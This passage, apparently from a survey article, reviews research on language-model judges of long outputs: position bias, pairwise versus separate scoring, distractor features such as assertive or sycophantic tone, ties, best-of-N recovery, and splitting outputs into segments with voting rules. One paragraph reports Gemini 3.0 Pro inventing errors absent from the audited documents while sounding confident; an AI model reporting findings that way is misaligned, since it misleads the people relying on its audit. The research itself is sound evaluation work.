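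In a preliminary test on two tasks, some judges were nearly always right when the source was shorter than 1,000 tokens, but all of them fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000 tokens, which Tang and colleagues describe as close to random choice. Results on the full set of pairs were more mixed. The table shows accuracy by source length for some of the judges, rounded to whole percentages.

| Judge | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
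|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 48% | 35% | 23% | 45% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60% | 52% | 56% | 53% | 65% | 87% |

A judge that guessed would score about 50%, so the scores far below that must have another cause. Gemma 2 accepts only about 8,000 tokens, which explains its zeros. Tang and colleagues also found that judges given long sources often ignored the required answer format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. For these judges, the table partly measures whether they returned a usable verdict.

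The rise for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro is just as hard to interpret. The mix of tasks changes with length, with questions about a single document growing from 4% of the benchmark at 4,000 tokens to 45% at 128,000. But if the pairs have the same mix of tasks as the whole benchmark, this shift would account for only about three points of Gemini's 23-point rise, based on its average accuracy on each task. The pairs with the longest sources may be easier for some other reason, perhaps because weaker models answer so badly from a very long source that the better response stands out.

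### Possible causes

Language models often retrieve a fact from the beginning or end of a long prompt more reliably than from the middle, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a typical test, in which one of 30 passages contains the answer to a question and the experimenters vary that passage's position. Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's errors fit this pattern. They fit it less well if GPT-4o read both versions in one prompt, because the end of the first version and the start of the second would then be near the middle.

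One proposed cause is the models' architecture. In a transformer that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The earliest tokens therefore feed into everything that follows, and their influence builds up from layer to layer. The last token has a different advantage, because residual connections carry its content directly to the output. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shaped pattern mathematically and found it in untrained GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks.

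This shows where the bias may start, but training must change it a great deal. In Chowdhury's formula, the influence of the middle of the prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/(H − 1)!, where H is the number of layers. That factor is about 4 × 10⁻²³ for a 24-layer network, but trained models do use the middle of their prompts.

The pattern also isn't universal. In *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026), models had to mark the important statements in a document, and their errors clustered in the first third, mostly because they missed important statements there. The Skywork classifier, too, favoured the end of the text over the beginning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from its training. The two texts in a training pair begin with the same instruction and differ only in the response that follows, so the classifier may learn to concentrate on the later part of its input. This could explain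 why it would give little weight to the instruction, but it is less clear why it would favour the end of a long response over its beginning. Classifiers of this kind usually compute their score at the last token, which could also favour nearby text. The inserted-error test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the training examples matters. They built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained both classifiers and generative judges on each group. On Long-form RewardBench, the classifiers performed about equally well whichever group they had trained on, while the generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts. But the experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether longer training examples help a judge find errors in the middle of a text.

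Tang and colleagues also trained judges for long inputs. They picked out the relevant parts of a long source and had a strong model judge the responses from those parts alone. They then put the irrelevant text back and trained the smaller judge to reach the same verdict from the full source. A second stage rewarded explanations that matched the verdict. For Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge whose normal limit is 32,000 tokens, accuracy stayed at 65.4% with sources of 4,000 tokens but rose from 0.8% to 73.9% with sources of 128,000. Much of that gain must come from returning valid verdicts, since guessing would score 50%. Two classifiers gained only about two points from similar training, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that classifiers depend less on the length of their training texts.

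Tang and colleagues also compared how much attention a model gave each part of its input with a measure of how strongly that part affected its prediction. The model gave too little attention to influential passages and too much to irrelevant ones. This is consistent with uneven attention causing wrong verdicts, but it doesn't show that correcting the attention would fix the verdicts.

### Newer judges

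More recent models still miss flaws in short texts. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, gave judges two versions of a proposal for a machine learning experiment, one with a flaw inserted in its method. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the flaw typically changes only 2% of the text. A judge got credit only if it chose the sound version in both orders, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 reached 77.9%. That probably understates its general ability, because they removed many easy pairs and estimate that only 86% of the remaining ones are valid.

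In many of these failures, the judge was able to identify the flaw. When a model was right in only one order, Ebadian and colleagues had another model check its explanation for the correct choice. The more capable judges had usually identified the flaw there, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of such cases, but they chose the flawed proposal when the order was reversed. In one example, a judge called the same exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and a perfect solution in the other. A wrong verdict in an inserted-error test may likewise mean that the judge saw the error and didn't think it mattered.

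The severity of an error also affects whether a judge reports it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested AI reviewers that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Code. Almost every system detected more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

The prompt also affects how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older vision-language models found 12.1% of known errors in manuscripts when given an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the content. A judge asked only which of two reports is better may therefore miss errors it could find if asked to look for them.

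A newer model can still fail badly when given a large amount of text. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for 180 errors inserted in 60 documents. It found 50% when given one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. In the large batches, it apparently didn't process everything, and it invented errors that weren't in any of the documents. This is a more extreme failure than overlooking the middle of a report, and someone who read only the model's confident findings would not have known about it.

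Inserted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several review systems on contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers, and all of them did worse on real mistakes. People who read 50 of the inserted contradictions judged that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, which may have made those contradictions easier to spot.

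People also miss errors in long texts. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether an AI answer was correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of recognising a wrong answer if it was of medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. In He and colleagues' test, people found 44% of the errors that required financial reasoning, while GPT-4o found 57% but raised far more false alarms. If experts overlook an error in a long report, a judge that notices it and marks the report down may count as wrong.

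## Comparing two outputs or scoring each one separately

A judge that compares two reports can check each against the other. If only one report discusses a tax risk, the judge can detect the omission even if it would never have identified the risk on its own. A judge that scores one report at a time has to determine what a good report would contain without a second report for reference. But it can give two equally good reports the same score, whereas a judge that compares them usually picks a winner even when the prompt allows a tie.

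Scoring each output separately produces too many ties. Language models tend to use only a few of the numbers on a scale, so two reports that differ in dozens of ways can easily get the same score. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity.

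Researchers disagree about which format is more reliable. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a study of panels of judges, cites earlier work in which comparisons were more stable than scores and closer to human judgments. But in *The Comparative Trap* (2024), Jeong, Park and colleagues found that judges favour wordy and authoritative-sounding answers more when they compare two outputs than when they score each one separately.

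### Distractor features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this effect in detail. They define a *distractor feature* as a property that is irrelevant to the criterion the judge must apply. Let x be the request, p the criterion and y a response, and let y_f be the same response with the feature added, so that the two are equally good on p. The judge is distracted if its verdict R changes anyway:

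R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

They studied three such features: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (wordier and more complex language) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone).

One of their two datasets, IFEval-TweakSet, has 400 requests, each with a question and three formatting instructions (such as to use bullet points) that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three instructions, then rewrote them with each distractor. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict on an original and its rewrite is a tie.

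The other dataset was MT-Bench, whose open-ended answers have no such objective check. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had another model, o3-mini, add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its content, and asked the judge again. They counted a flip if the judge preferred the rewritten answer.

The four judges were small and large versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When comparing, each judge was given each pair of responses in both orders and could choose either response or a tie. When scoring, it rated each response from 1 to 7, and the final score was the average of the seven possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

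| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Ties on matched pairs when comparing | Equal scores on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, a distractor flipped about 35% of comparisons and 9% of preferences based on scores. The larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones, and all three distractors had about the same effect.

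Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a distractor could make judges favor a worse response. They took responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Before this change, the two large judges could generally identify the better response, whether they compared the two or scored each one separately. Afterwards, their accuracy fell sharply when they compared responses, especially if the worse one broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed when they scored them separately.

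### Whether coarse scores explain the robustness

Part of the robustness of separate scoring could come from rounding. Suppose a judge's underlying impressions of two answers are 5.6 and 5.9, and a confident tone raises the first to 6.1. In a direct comparison, the judge would now prefer the first answer instead of the second. If it gives whole-number scores, both answers get a 6 with or without the confident tone, even though the tone changed the judge's impression.

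Weighted averages almost never come out exactly equal, so the high rate of equal scores means that either Tripathi and colleagues rounded the averages or the judges put practically all their probability on one number. The paper gives no rounding rule, so it isn't clear how much rounding contributed to the 9% flip rate. If the flips were counted from unrounded averages, rounding contributed nothing. The matched responses also followed every instruction, so a judge could have given nearly all of them the top score.

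But rounding can't explain the results of the test with worse responses. A judge was counted as right in that test only if it gave the better response a higher score, so ties would have lowered its accuracy. Separate scoring seems to be less affected by distractors than direct comparison when the criterion is as clear as formatting.

The flips on MT-Bench are harder to interpret. The test has no control in which o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in a neutral tone, so some flips may come from the rewriting itself. o3-mini may have made clumsy answers clearer, which would be a good reason to prefer them. Comparisons also produce a winner when two answers are nearly tied, and almost any change could flip the result.

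The matched pairs aren't always well matched, either. In one published example, the instructions forbid the words "yes" and "no", but the assertive rewrite uses "no" twice, so the original should win rather than tie.

A ranking can also be stable without being accurate. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models in MT-Bench by Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses, and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons and much less in the one based on separate scores. But before this change, the bottom three models in the score-based ranking were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. GPT-4 was almost certainly the best of the six, so that ranking was already inaccurate.

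### When a tie counts as an error

Long-form RewardBench found the opposite on outputs averaging about 3,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested generative models in two modes. In selection, the model read all the outputs in one prompt and picked the best. In scoring, it rated each output separately and was right only if the best output scored strictly higher than all the others. Every model in the table did much better in selection.

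| Model | Scoring | Scoring with random tie-breaks, at most | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.1% | 77% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 70% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.1% | 71% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.7% | 68% | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.2% | 65% | 69.0% |

The table leaves out Claude Opus 4, because its published total for scoring is lower than its result on every part of the benchmark.

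Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to equal scores, and some of the results support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on only 6.8% of the questions with retrieved documents, while picking at random would be right on 25%. In most of its failures there, it probably gave both outputs the same score.

The third column estimates how much ties could matter. If we broke ties at random, an output tied for first with one other would win half the time, and less often if more were tied, so at most half of the failures could become successes. Ties could explain the whole gap between the modes for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Selection would still be ahead for Gemini and the two Claude models, though by less than a point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These limits are generous because they assume that every failure was a two-way tie for first place, so selection probably has a real advantage for some of the models.

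Huang and colleagues' benchmark also favours selection because Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairwise check removed the sets that are hard to decide by comparison, but not those that are hard to decide by scoring.

Separate scoring can work well on long outputs if the scores are fine enough. The benchmark's top model is a classifier that scores each output separately but almost never produces ties, because it outputs a decimal number rather than a rating from a short scale. The labels also started as separate scores, which GPT-4o gave using weighted criteria. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o picked out the labelled winner only 32% of the time when it later scored the same outputs in the test. A weighted sum over several criteria probably ties much less often than a single overall score.

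The two studies' results are compatible because a tie is always right on Tripathi and colleagues' matched pairs but always wrong on Long-form RewardBench. A judge that gave every output a 7 would get a perfect score on the matched pairs and zero on the benchmark. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which studies whether citations sway judges, therefore tests pairs with equivalent content separately from pairs that differ moderately in quality.

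### Getting finer scores

A longer scoring scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from RewardBench, an older test with mostly short answers. When they took the most likely score for each answer, 17% of pairs tied on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale.

A better method is to average all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge gives one answer an 8 with 90% probability and another an 8 with 60% probability, and otherwise gives each a 7, the most likely score for both is 8, but their averages are 7.9 and 7.6. On the nine-point scale, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

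Nearly all of this gain came from the tied pairs. Wang and colleagues gave half credit for a tie, and the average was right on 72% of the pairs that had tied. This adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points. On many of these pairs, the judge had a usable preference that the single number didn't show.

GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared two answers, which was better than when it scored each one separately, even when the scores were averaged. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scoring, at 79.3% against at most 74.2% for comparing. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be more capable to make use of a second answer in the prompt.

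In Licht and colleagues' study of political texts, averaged scores were at least as good as comparisons, even for models with around 70 billion parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's scores for the negativity of advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, against 0.87 for its comparisons. When scores were not averaged, comparisons were better. But the texts were mostly short, and each judgment covered a single trait, which is simpler to judge than the overall quality of a report.

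Averaging helps less when a judge puts nearly all its probability on one number. Llama-3.3-70B often did this, and its scores stayed bunched together. Wang and colleagues report that having the judge write out its reasoning first makes such concentrated probabilities more likely. Many commercial models also give users access to only some of the probabilities. Finer scores could also make distractors matter again, since small differences in score may reflect tone as well as quality.

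### Good correlation, bad choices

A judge's scores can agree well with the reference scores overall and still be of little use for choosing among answers to the same request. In an invented example of this, an expert and a judge each score three reports, A, B and C, on each of three requests.

| Request | Expert's scores (A, B, C) | Judge's scores (A, B, C) | Best report | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
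| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 8 | A | three-way tie |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 5, 6, 5 | A | B |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 3 | A | C |

Across all nine reports, the judge's scores correlate at 0.92 with the expert's, because both score reports on the easy request high and those on the hard one low. But that doesn't help us choose a report for any one request. If we break the three-way tie at random, the reports the judge chooses have an average expert score of 4.7. Choosing at random would give 5.0, and always choosing the best would give 6.0.

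Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chat models' answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each request from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the dataset, which he describes as only a proxy for true quality. He also calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices achieved:

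recovery = (average quality of the judge's choices − average of random choices) ÷ (average of the best answers − average of random choices)

The overall correlation was 0.47, but recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied.

The overall correlation combines agreement about which requests got good answers with agreement about which answer to a request is better. Differences between requests made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the correlation splits up like this:

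0.47 = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The correlation within requests, r_within, was 0.27, which makes the last term about 0.06. Nearly all of the 0.47 therefore comes from differences between requests, which don't help with choosing an answer.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve this. Landesberg adjusted the scores of five judges to match the reference scores more closely without changing how each judge ranked the answers. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed because the rankings were the same.

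Comparing answers directly helped a great deal when there were only two. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave ties 59.8% of the time when it scored each answer separately and 3.9% of the time when it compared them, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied even though the reference rated one answer better. GPT-5 chose the better answer in 78.5% of those pairs when it had to compare them, so comparison detected real differences that the scores missed. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises both recovery figures.

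With four answers to choose from, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 requests, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 requests. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. Both samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is far above its 21.0% in the main test, so sampling luck is probably not the only difference between the two tests. These results are weak evidence against comparison, but they show that an advantage on pairs may not carry over to a larger set, where the method of combining the verdicts also matters.

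### When each format works better

The evidence for comparison is strongest when there are only two outputs, the judge is a strong model and somebody has to pick one. Comparison can reveal differences that a single score would hide. It is riskier when the outputs may be equally good, because the judge will usually name a winner anyway, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that such verdicts often change when the judge repeats the comparison. It is also riskier when the systems being judged can learn to write in a style the judge favors.

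Separate scoring suits clear criteria that a judge can check in one output, such as whether it follows the instructions. It also suits cases where users need to know how good an output is on its own. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on students' mathematical solutions, gives the example of grading against a rubric. Smaller judges may also do better with separate scoring. But a single whole-number score is usually too coarse for choosing among similar outputs, so it helps to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, or to add up scores on several criteria.

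Scoring many outputs separately takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs, and the scores always form a consistent ranking. Putting several outputs in one prompt also reduces the number of calls, but then the verdict on two of them can depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank three responses and then replaced one of them. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

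Another disadvantage of comparing long outputs is that it at least doubles the text in the prompt. GPT-4o missed more inserted errors as responses grew longer, so reading one output at a time might help it notice them. None of these studies compared the two formats at different output lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

A judge can also combine the two formats. In PREPAIR, a method by Jeong and colleagues, the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them. This method did better than ordinary comparison on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers, and better than separate scoring on MT-Bench.

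## How outputs are split and the verdicts combined

Direct comparison and separate scoring both require the judge to read at least one whole output in a single prompt. A developer who doubts that a judge can read 20,000 tokens carefully can instead split the outputs into short segments, have the judge assess them, and combine the verdicts into an overall preference. The developer must also choose the segment boundaries, match each segment with its counterpart in the other output, and decide what context to include with it. Each of these steps can cause errors that don't arise when the judge reads the whole outputs.

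### Choosing the boundaries

The easiest method is to cut the output after a fixed number of tokens, but a cut can separate a claim from its evidence, which makes the claim look unsupported to the judge. Splitting at the output's own divisions mostly avoids this. *Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats one or more sections of a scientific paper as a segment. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) splits novels, which average 121,000 tokens each, into chapters.

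Agent trajectories have no chapters. Huawei's CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, built a tool called STITCH for recordings of coding agents that are too long for a judge's prompt. STITCH looks for safe points to cut, such as just after the agent has received the result of a command or when the user gives a new instruction. A point at which a command is still running is not safe. Segments also have a minimum and a maximum length, L_min and L_max, so segment k ends at step

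tₖ = the earlier of (the first safe point at least L_min steps after tₖ₋₁) and (tₖ₋₁ + L_max)

Suppose the minimum segment length is 20 steps, the maximum is 40, and the last segment ended at step 100. If steps 112, 123 and 131 are safe points, STITCH cuts at 123. If there is no safe point between steps 120 and 140, it cuts at 140 anyway, which may separate a command from its result.

There is no established best length for a segment. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) compared chunks of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and found that longer chunks were more coherent, but it used 4,000 so that it could still test how well models recall facts from different positions. It was splitting source books rather than outputs to be judged. Shorter segments give a judge less text in which to overlook an error, but more faults then span several segments.

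### Matching segments that come in different orders

A judge can compare two translations of a novel chapter by chapter, but research reports rarely line up this way. Suppose report X covers the market, regulation, costs, tax and recommendations, in that order, while report Y covers recommendations, costs, tax, the market and regulation. Both orders are reasonable, but matching by position would pair X's market analysis with Y's recommendations, and none of the five pairs would share a topic. PORTIA, the method in *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has this limitation because it keeps the segments of both answers in their original order.

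Matching by topic works if each report covers each topic in one place. If X discusses tax in every section while Y gives it a chapter, a matching program that picks only X's longest passage on tax will make X's coverage look thin. A topic may also appear in only one report. A program that always returns the most similar passage will then hide the omission by supplying an unrelated paragraph, so it must be able to report that it found no match. The judge can then decide whether the other report left out something important or was right to skip a digression.

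*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses written guidelines to match passages. A model first turns each report into a graph that links its claims, conditions and evidence to passages in the text. For each guideline, such as one on the quality of the reasoning, the system finds relevant passages anywhere in the two reports and records how they differ. The judge uses this material to choose one of five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better. If the search misses a passage, the report may lose credit for something it contains. The judge assesses readability from the original reports, which makes sense because passages taken out of order show little about how well a report is organised.

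Monocle, STITCH, and Yang and Jin's chapter method score the segments of each output separately, so they don't need to match segments between outputs. But scores on a short scale often tie, as they do for whole outputs.

### What context goes with a segment

A judge can't tell whether the last chapter of a novel resolves the plot unless it knows the plot. Yang and Jin therefore include a summary of the earlier chapters in each prompt, along with the book's genre and premise. Monocle includes the part of the source material that the section should cover.

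STITCH uses a running memory. After reading a segment, the judge writes a short summary of the agent's state, which then goes into the prompt for the next segment:

(Sₖ, mₖ) = f(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁)

Here Bₖ is the segment, mₖ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous one, and f is the judge. The judge returns an updated memory, mₖ, and a list of sub-tasks, Sₖ, each with a summary and a score from 1 to 10. The memory lets the judge recognise that a test is failing because of an edit made 80 steps earlier. But if the judge leaves that edit out of the memory, it will have no record of it when judging later segments.

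*BooookScore* (2023), a study of summarising books, found that summarising the parts separately and then merging the summaries gave more coherent results than updating a single summary, but could lose detail.

A running memory also covers only the earlier segments. An agent that reads a configuration file may seem to be wasting time until it uses a setting from that file 50 steps later. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) gave six judges either the steps up to an action or the whole trajectory, with the outcome label hidden in both cases. The judges recognised the contribution of some early actions much better when they saw the whole trajectory. A judge that works through segments in order would need a second pass to correct its early scores.

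Passing on earlier verdicts is riskier than passing on facts. Yang and Jin tried a method in which the judge updated its review and scores after each chapter. If its early reviews were positive, they tended to stay positive even when later chapters had problems, and negative early reviews persisted in the same way.

### Combining rules

Let vᵢ be the verdict on segment i: +1 if X is better, −1 if Y is better and 0 for a tie. The simplest rule is a majority vote:

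X wins if Σvᵢ > 0, Y wins if Σvᵢ < 0, and otherwise they tie

A weighted mean lets some segments count for more:

M = Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of segment i, and X wins if M is positive. Verdicts can also use a graded scale, such as −2 to +2, so that a large difference counts more than a small one.

A veto stops good segments from making up for a fatal fault. Let F(X) be 1 if the judge finds a fatal fault in any segment of X, and 0 otherwise:

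if F(X) = 1 and F(Y) = 0, Y wins; if F(X) = 0 and F(Y) = 1, X wins; otherwise the majority or the weighted mean decides

The rules can disagree about the same verdicts. In this invented example, a positive verdict favours X.

| Segment | Weight | Verdict | Fatal fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 2 | +1 | none |
| Regulation | 1 | +1 | none |
| Costs | 2 | +1 | Y exceeds the client's fixed budget |
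| Tax | 3 | −2 | none |
| Recommendations | 2 | −1 | none |

X wins the majority vote by three segments to two. The weighted mean is (2 + 1 + 2 − 6 − 2) / 10 = −0.3, so Y wins, mainly because its section on tax is much better. With a veto, X wins because Y's plan is unaffordable.

A majority vote counts every segment equally, even if some matter more. Weighting the segments can cause other problems. For example, weighting by length rewards padding. Any average also dilutes a serious failure in one segment. If 39 chapters of a novel score 4 out of 5 and the last scores 1, the mean is still 3.9, although a reader may feel that the ending ruined the book.

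A veto is sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly finds a fatal fault in 5% of sound segments, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fault 23% of sound outputs with five segments and 64% of those with 20. A veto therefore suits faults that a judge can identify clearly, such as a broken numerical limit. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) uses a judge to compare how two agents update their memory, and the judge's prompt describes breaking a hard constraint as a critical failure. This rule is softer than a veto because the judge still decides how much the failure counts.

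Another option is to give the partial verdicts to a final judge. In Monocle, the final judge receives the local scores and explanations and the text of the sections, so it can also assess the paper's structure. STITCH's final stage receives only the summaries and scores of the sub-tasks, and uses them to assess the agent's overall strategy, whether the agent completed the task, and whether it got stuck in loops.

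The CodeArts team tested STITCH only by training models on the material it selected, and did not compare its segment scores with expert judgments. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters trained this way solved 43.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 34.4% after training on trajectories selected by a more ordinary method. Models with more than 200 billion parameters gained around three points. These results suggest the selection was useful, but a statistical filter had already removed weak trajectories before STITCH scored any segments, so it's unclear how much the segment scores contributed.

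### When majority voting helps

The benefit of splitting depends on where the two outputs differ and whether the judge's errors coincide. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the correct overall verdict in five situations. The figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured.

| Situation | 5 segments | 21 segments |
|---|---|---|
| One output is better throughout, and each verdict is independently right 70% of the time | 83.7% | 97.4% |
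| The same, but half the time all the verdicts share one draw | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| One segment differs and the judge is right about it 90% of the time, but it guesses on the equal ones | 65.0% | 57.0% |
| The same, but the judge recognises the ties | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| The only fault is a contradiction between two segments | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With five independent verdicts, the overall verdict is right if at least three of them are:

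10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

This is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* lists its conditions: a choice between two options, a majority vote, competent voters, and independent votes. When the votes are verdicts on segments, the theorem also requires the same output to be better in every segment. Otherwise, a correct verdict on a segment can be a vote for the worse output overall.

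Under these assumptions, splitting is worthwhile if a judge that reads the whole outputs is right less than 83.7% of the time. When the assumptions fail, the gain can shrink or become a loss. If two of the five pairs are mismatched and the judge guesses on them, accuracy falls to 72.1%, barely above that of a single verdict. If each verdict is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the judge prefers a confident but inaccurate style, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time. The figures in the column for 21 segments also depend on the judge staying as accurate on much shorter passages, which is doubtful.

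### When the verdicts share an error

The same judge reads every segment, and the same system usually wrote all the segments of an output. If the judge likes the confident tone of one report, that preference can affect all five verdicts. Suppose that half the time a single draw, right with probability 70%, decides all of them, and that the rest of the time they are independent. The accuracy of the majority is then

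0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.768

Even with unlimited segments, the vote's accuracy would only reach 85%, because half the time the vote is no more accurate than a single verdict. Dietrich and List identify a similar problem with juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors who all see the same misleading evidence are likely to make the same mistake, so adding jurors doesn't make the majority certain to be right.

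A standard formula gives the number of independent verdicts that would contain as much evidence as n correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0.5. The five verdicts are therefore worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more segments could never raise that above two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind for panels of judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that correlated errors severely limit what these panels can do.

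The 50% correlation is an assumption, but a developer can estimate the real one by checking how often errors on segments of the same pair coincide. Agreement among the five verdicts isn't enough to show that errors are correlated, since the verdicts also agree when they are all right. Putting the same summary in every prompt can raise the correlation, because any mistake in the summary can affect every verdict. Including earlier verdicts in the prompts is likely to raise it further.

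### When only one segment differs

Two reports may be equally good except that one miscalculates a tax bill. If the judge gets that segment right 90% of the time and guesses on the other four, the majority is right if at least two guesses support a correct verdict on tax, or at least three make up for a wrong one:

0.9 × 11/16 + 0.1 × 5/16 = 0.65

A judge that always recognised the four ties would be right 90% of the time, because the tax segment alone would decide the result. Accuracy would fall to 83% if it recognised each tie 90% of the time, and to 70% if it recognised each tie half the time. These figures count a level overall vote as half right. Splitting the outputs more finely lowers accuracy, because each additional equal segment adds another guess.

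Judges rarely declare ties in direct comparisons, and splitting doesn't necessarily change that. Wu and colleagues' system, which combines guideline comparisons with scores for individual reports, identified none of the seven pairs that people labelled as ties overall.

Judging each pair in both orders can help. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge compared short continuations of web text this way. It declared a tie in only 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of the matches ended in ties because its two verdicts disagreed. If a judge always picks the first of two equal segments, swapping them turns every such guess into a tie and restores accuracy to 90%. If it guesses at random, its two guesses agree half the time, and accuracy rises only to 70%.

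*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a method for choosing among candidate solutions. It lets the judge answer "no preference" because forced choices between equally good candidates add noise. But when the verdicts from the two presentation orders disagree, the method picks a winner at random. In a vote over segments, these random picks would reintroduce the noise.

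Another remedy is to grade each verdict by strength. If the judge gives real differences a strength of 3 and its guesses a 1, four guesses can overturn the verdict on tax only if they all go against it. Accuracy is then 85%, assuming the judge also gives a strength of 3 when it gets the tax segment wrong.

### When the fault lies between segments

Suppose two reports are equally good except that one contradicts itself, putting a market at $4 billion in its first segment and $6 billion in its fourth. No single segment shows the error, so every verdict is a guess and the majority is right 50% of the time, however many segments there are. The majority can do even worse if the contradictory report reads better within each segment. If there are five segments and the judge prefers that report in each one 70% of the time, independently, the majority will choose the consistent report only 16.3% of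 the time.

A judge that reads segments separately can also miss a plot hole, a chapter that repeats an earlier one, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence in another section. Smaller segments make this more common because related sentences are more likely to be in different segments. A running memory helps only if it preserves the relevant fact. For example, STITCH's final stage could detect that an agent contradicted itself only if the summaries kept both statements.

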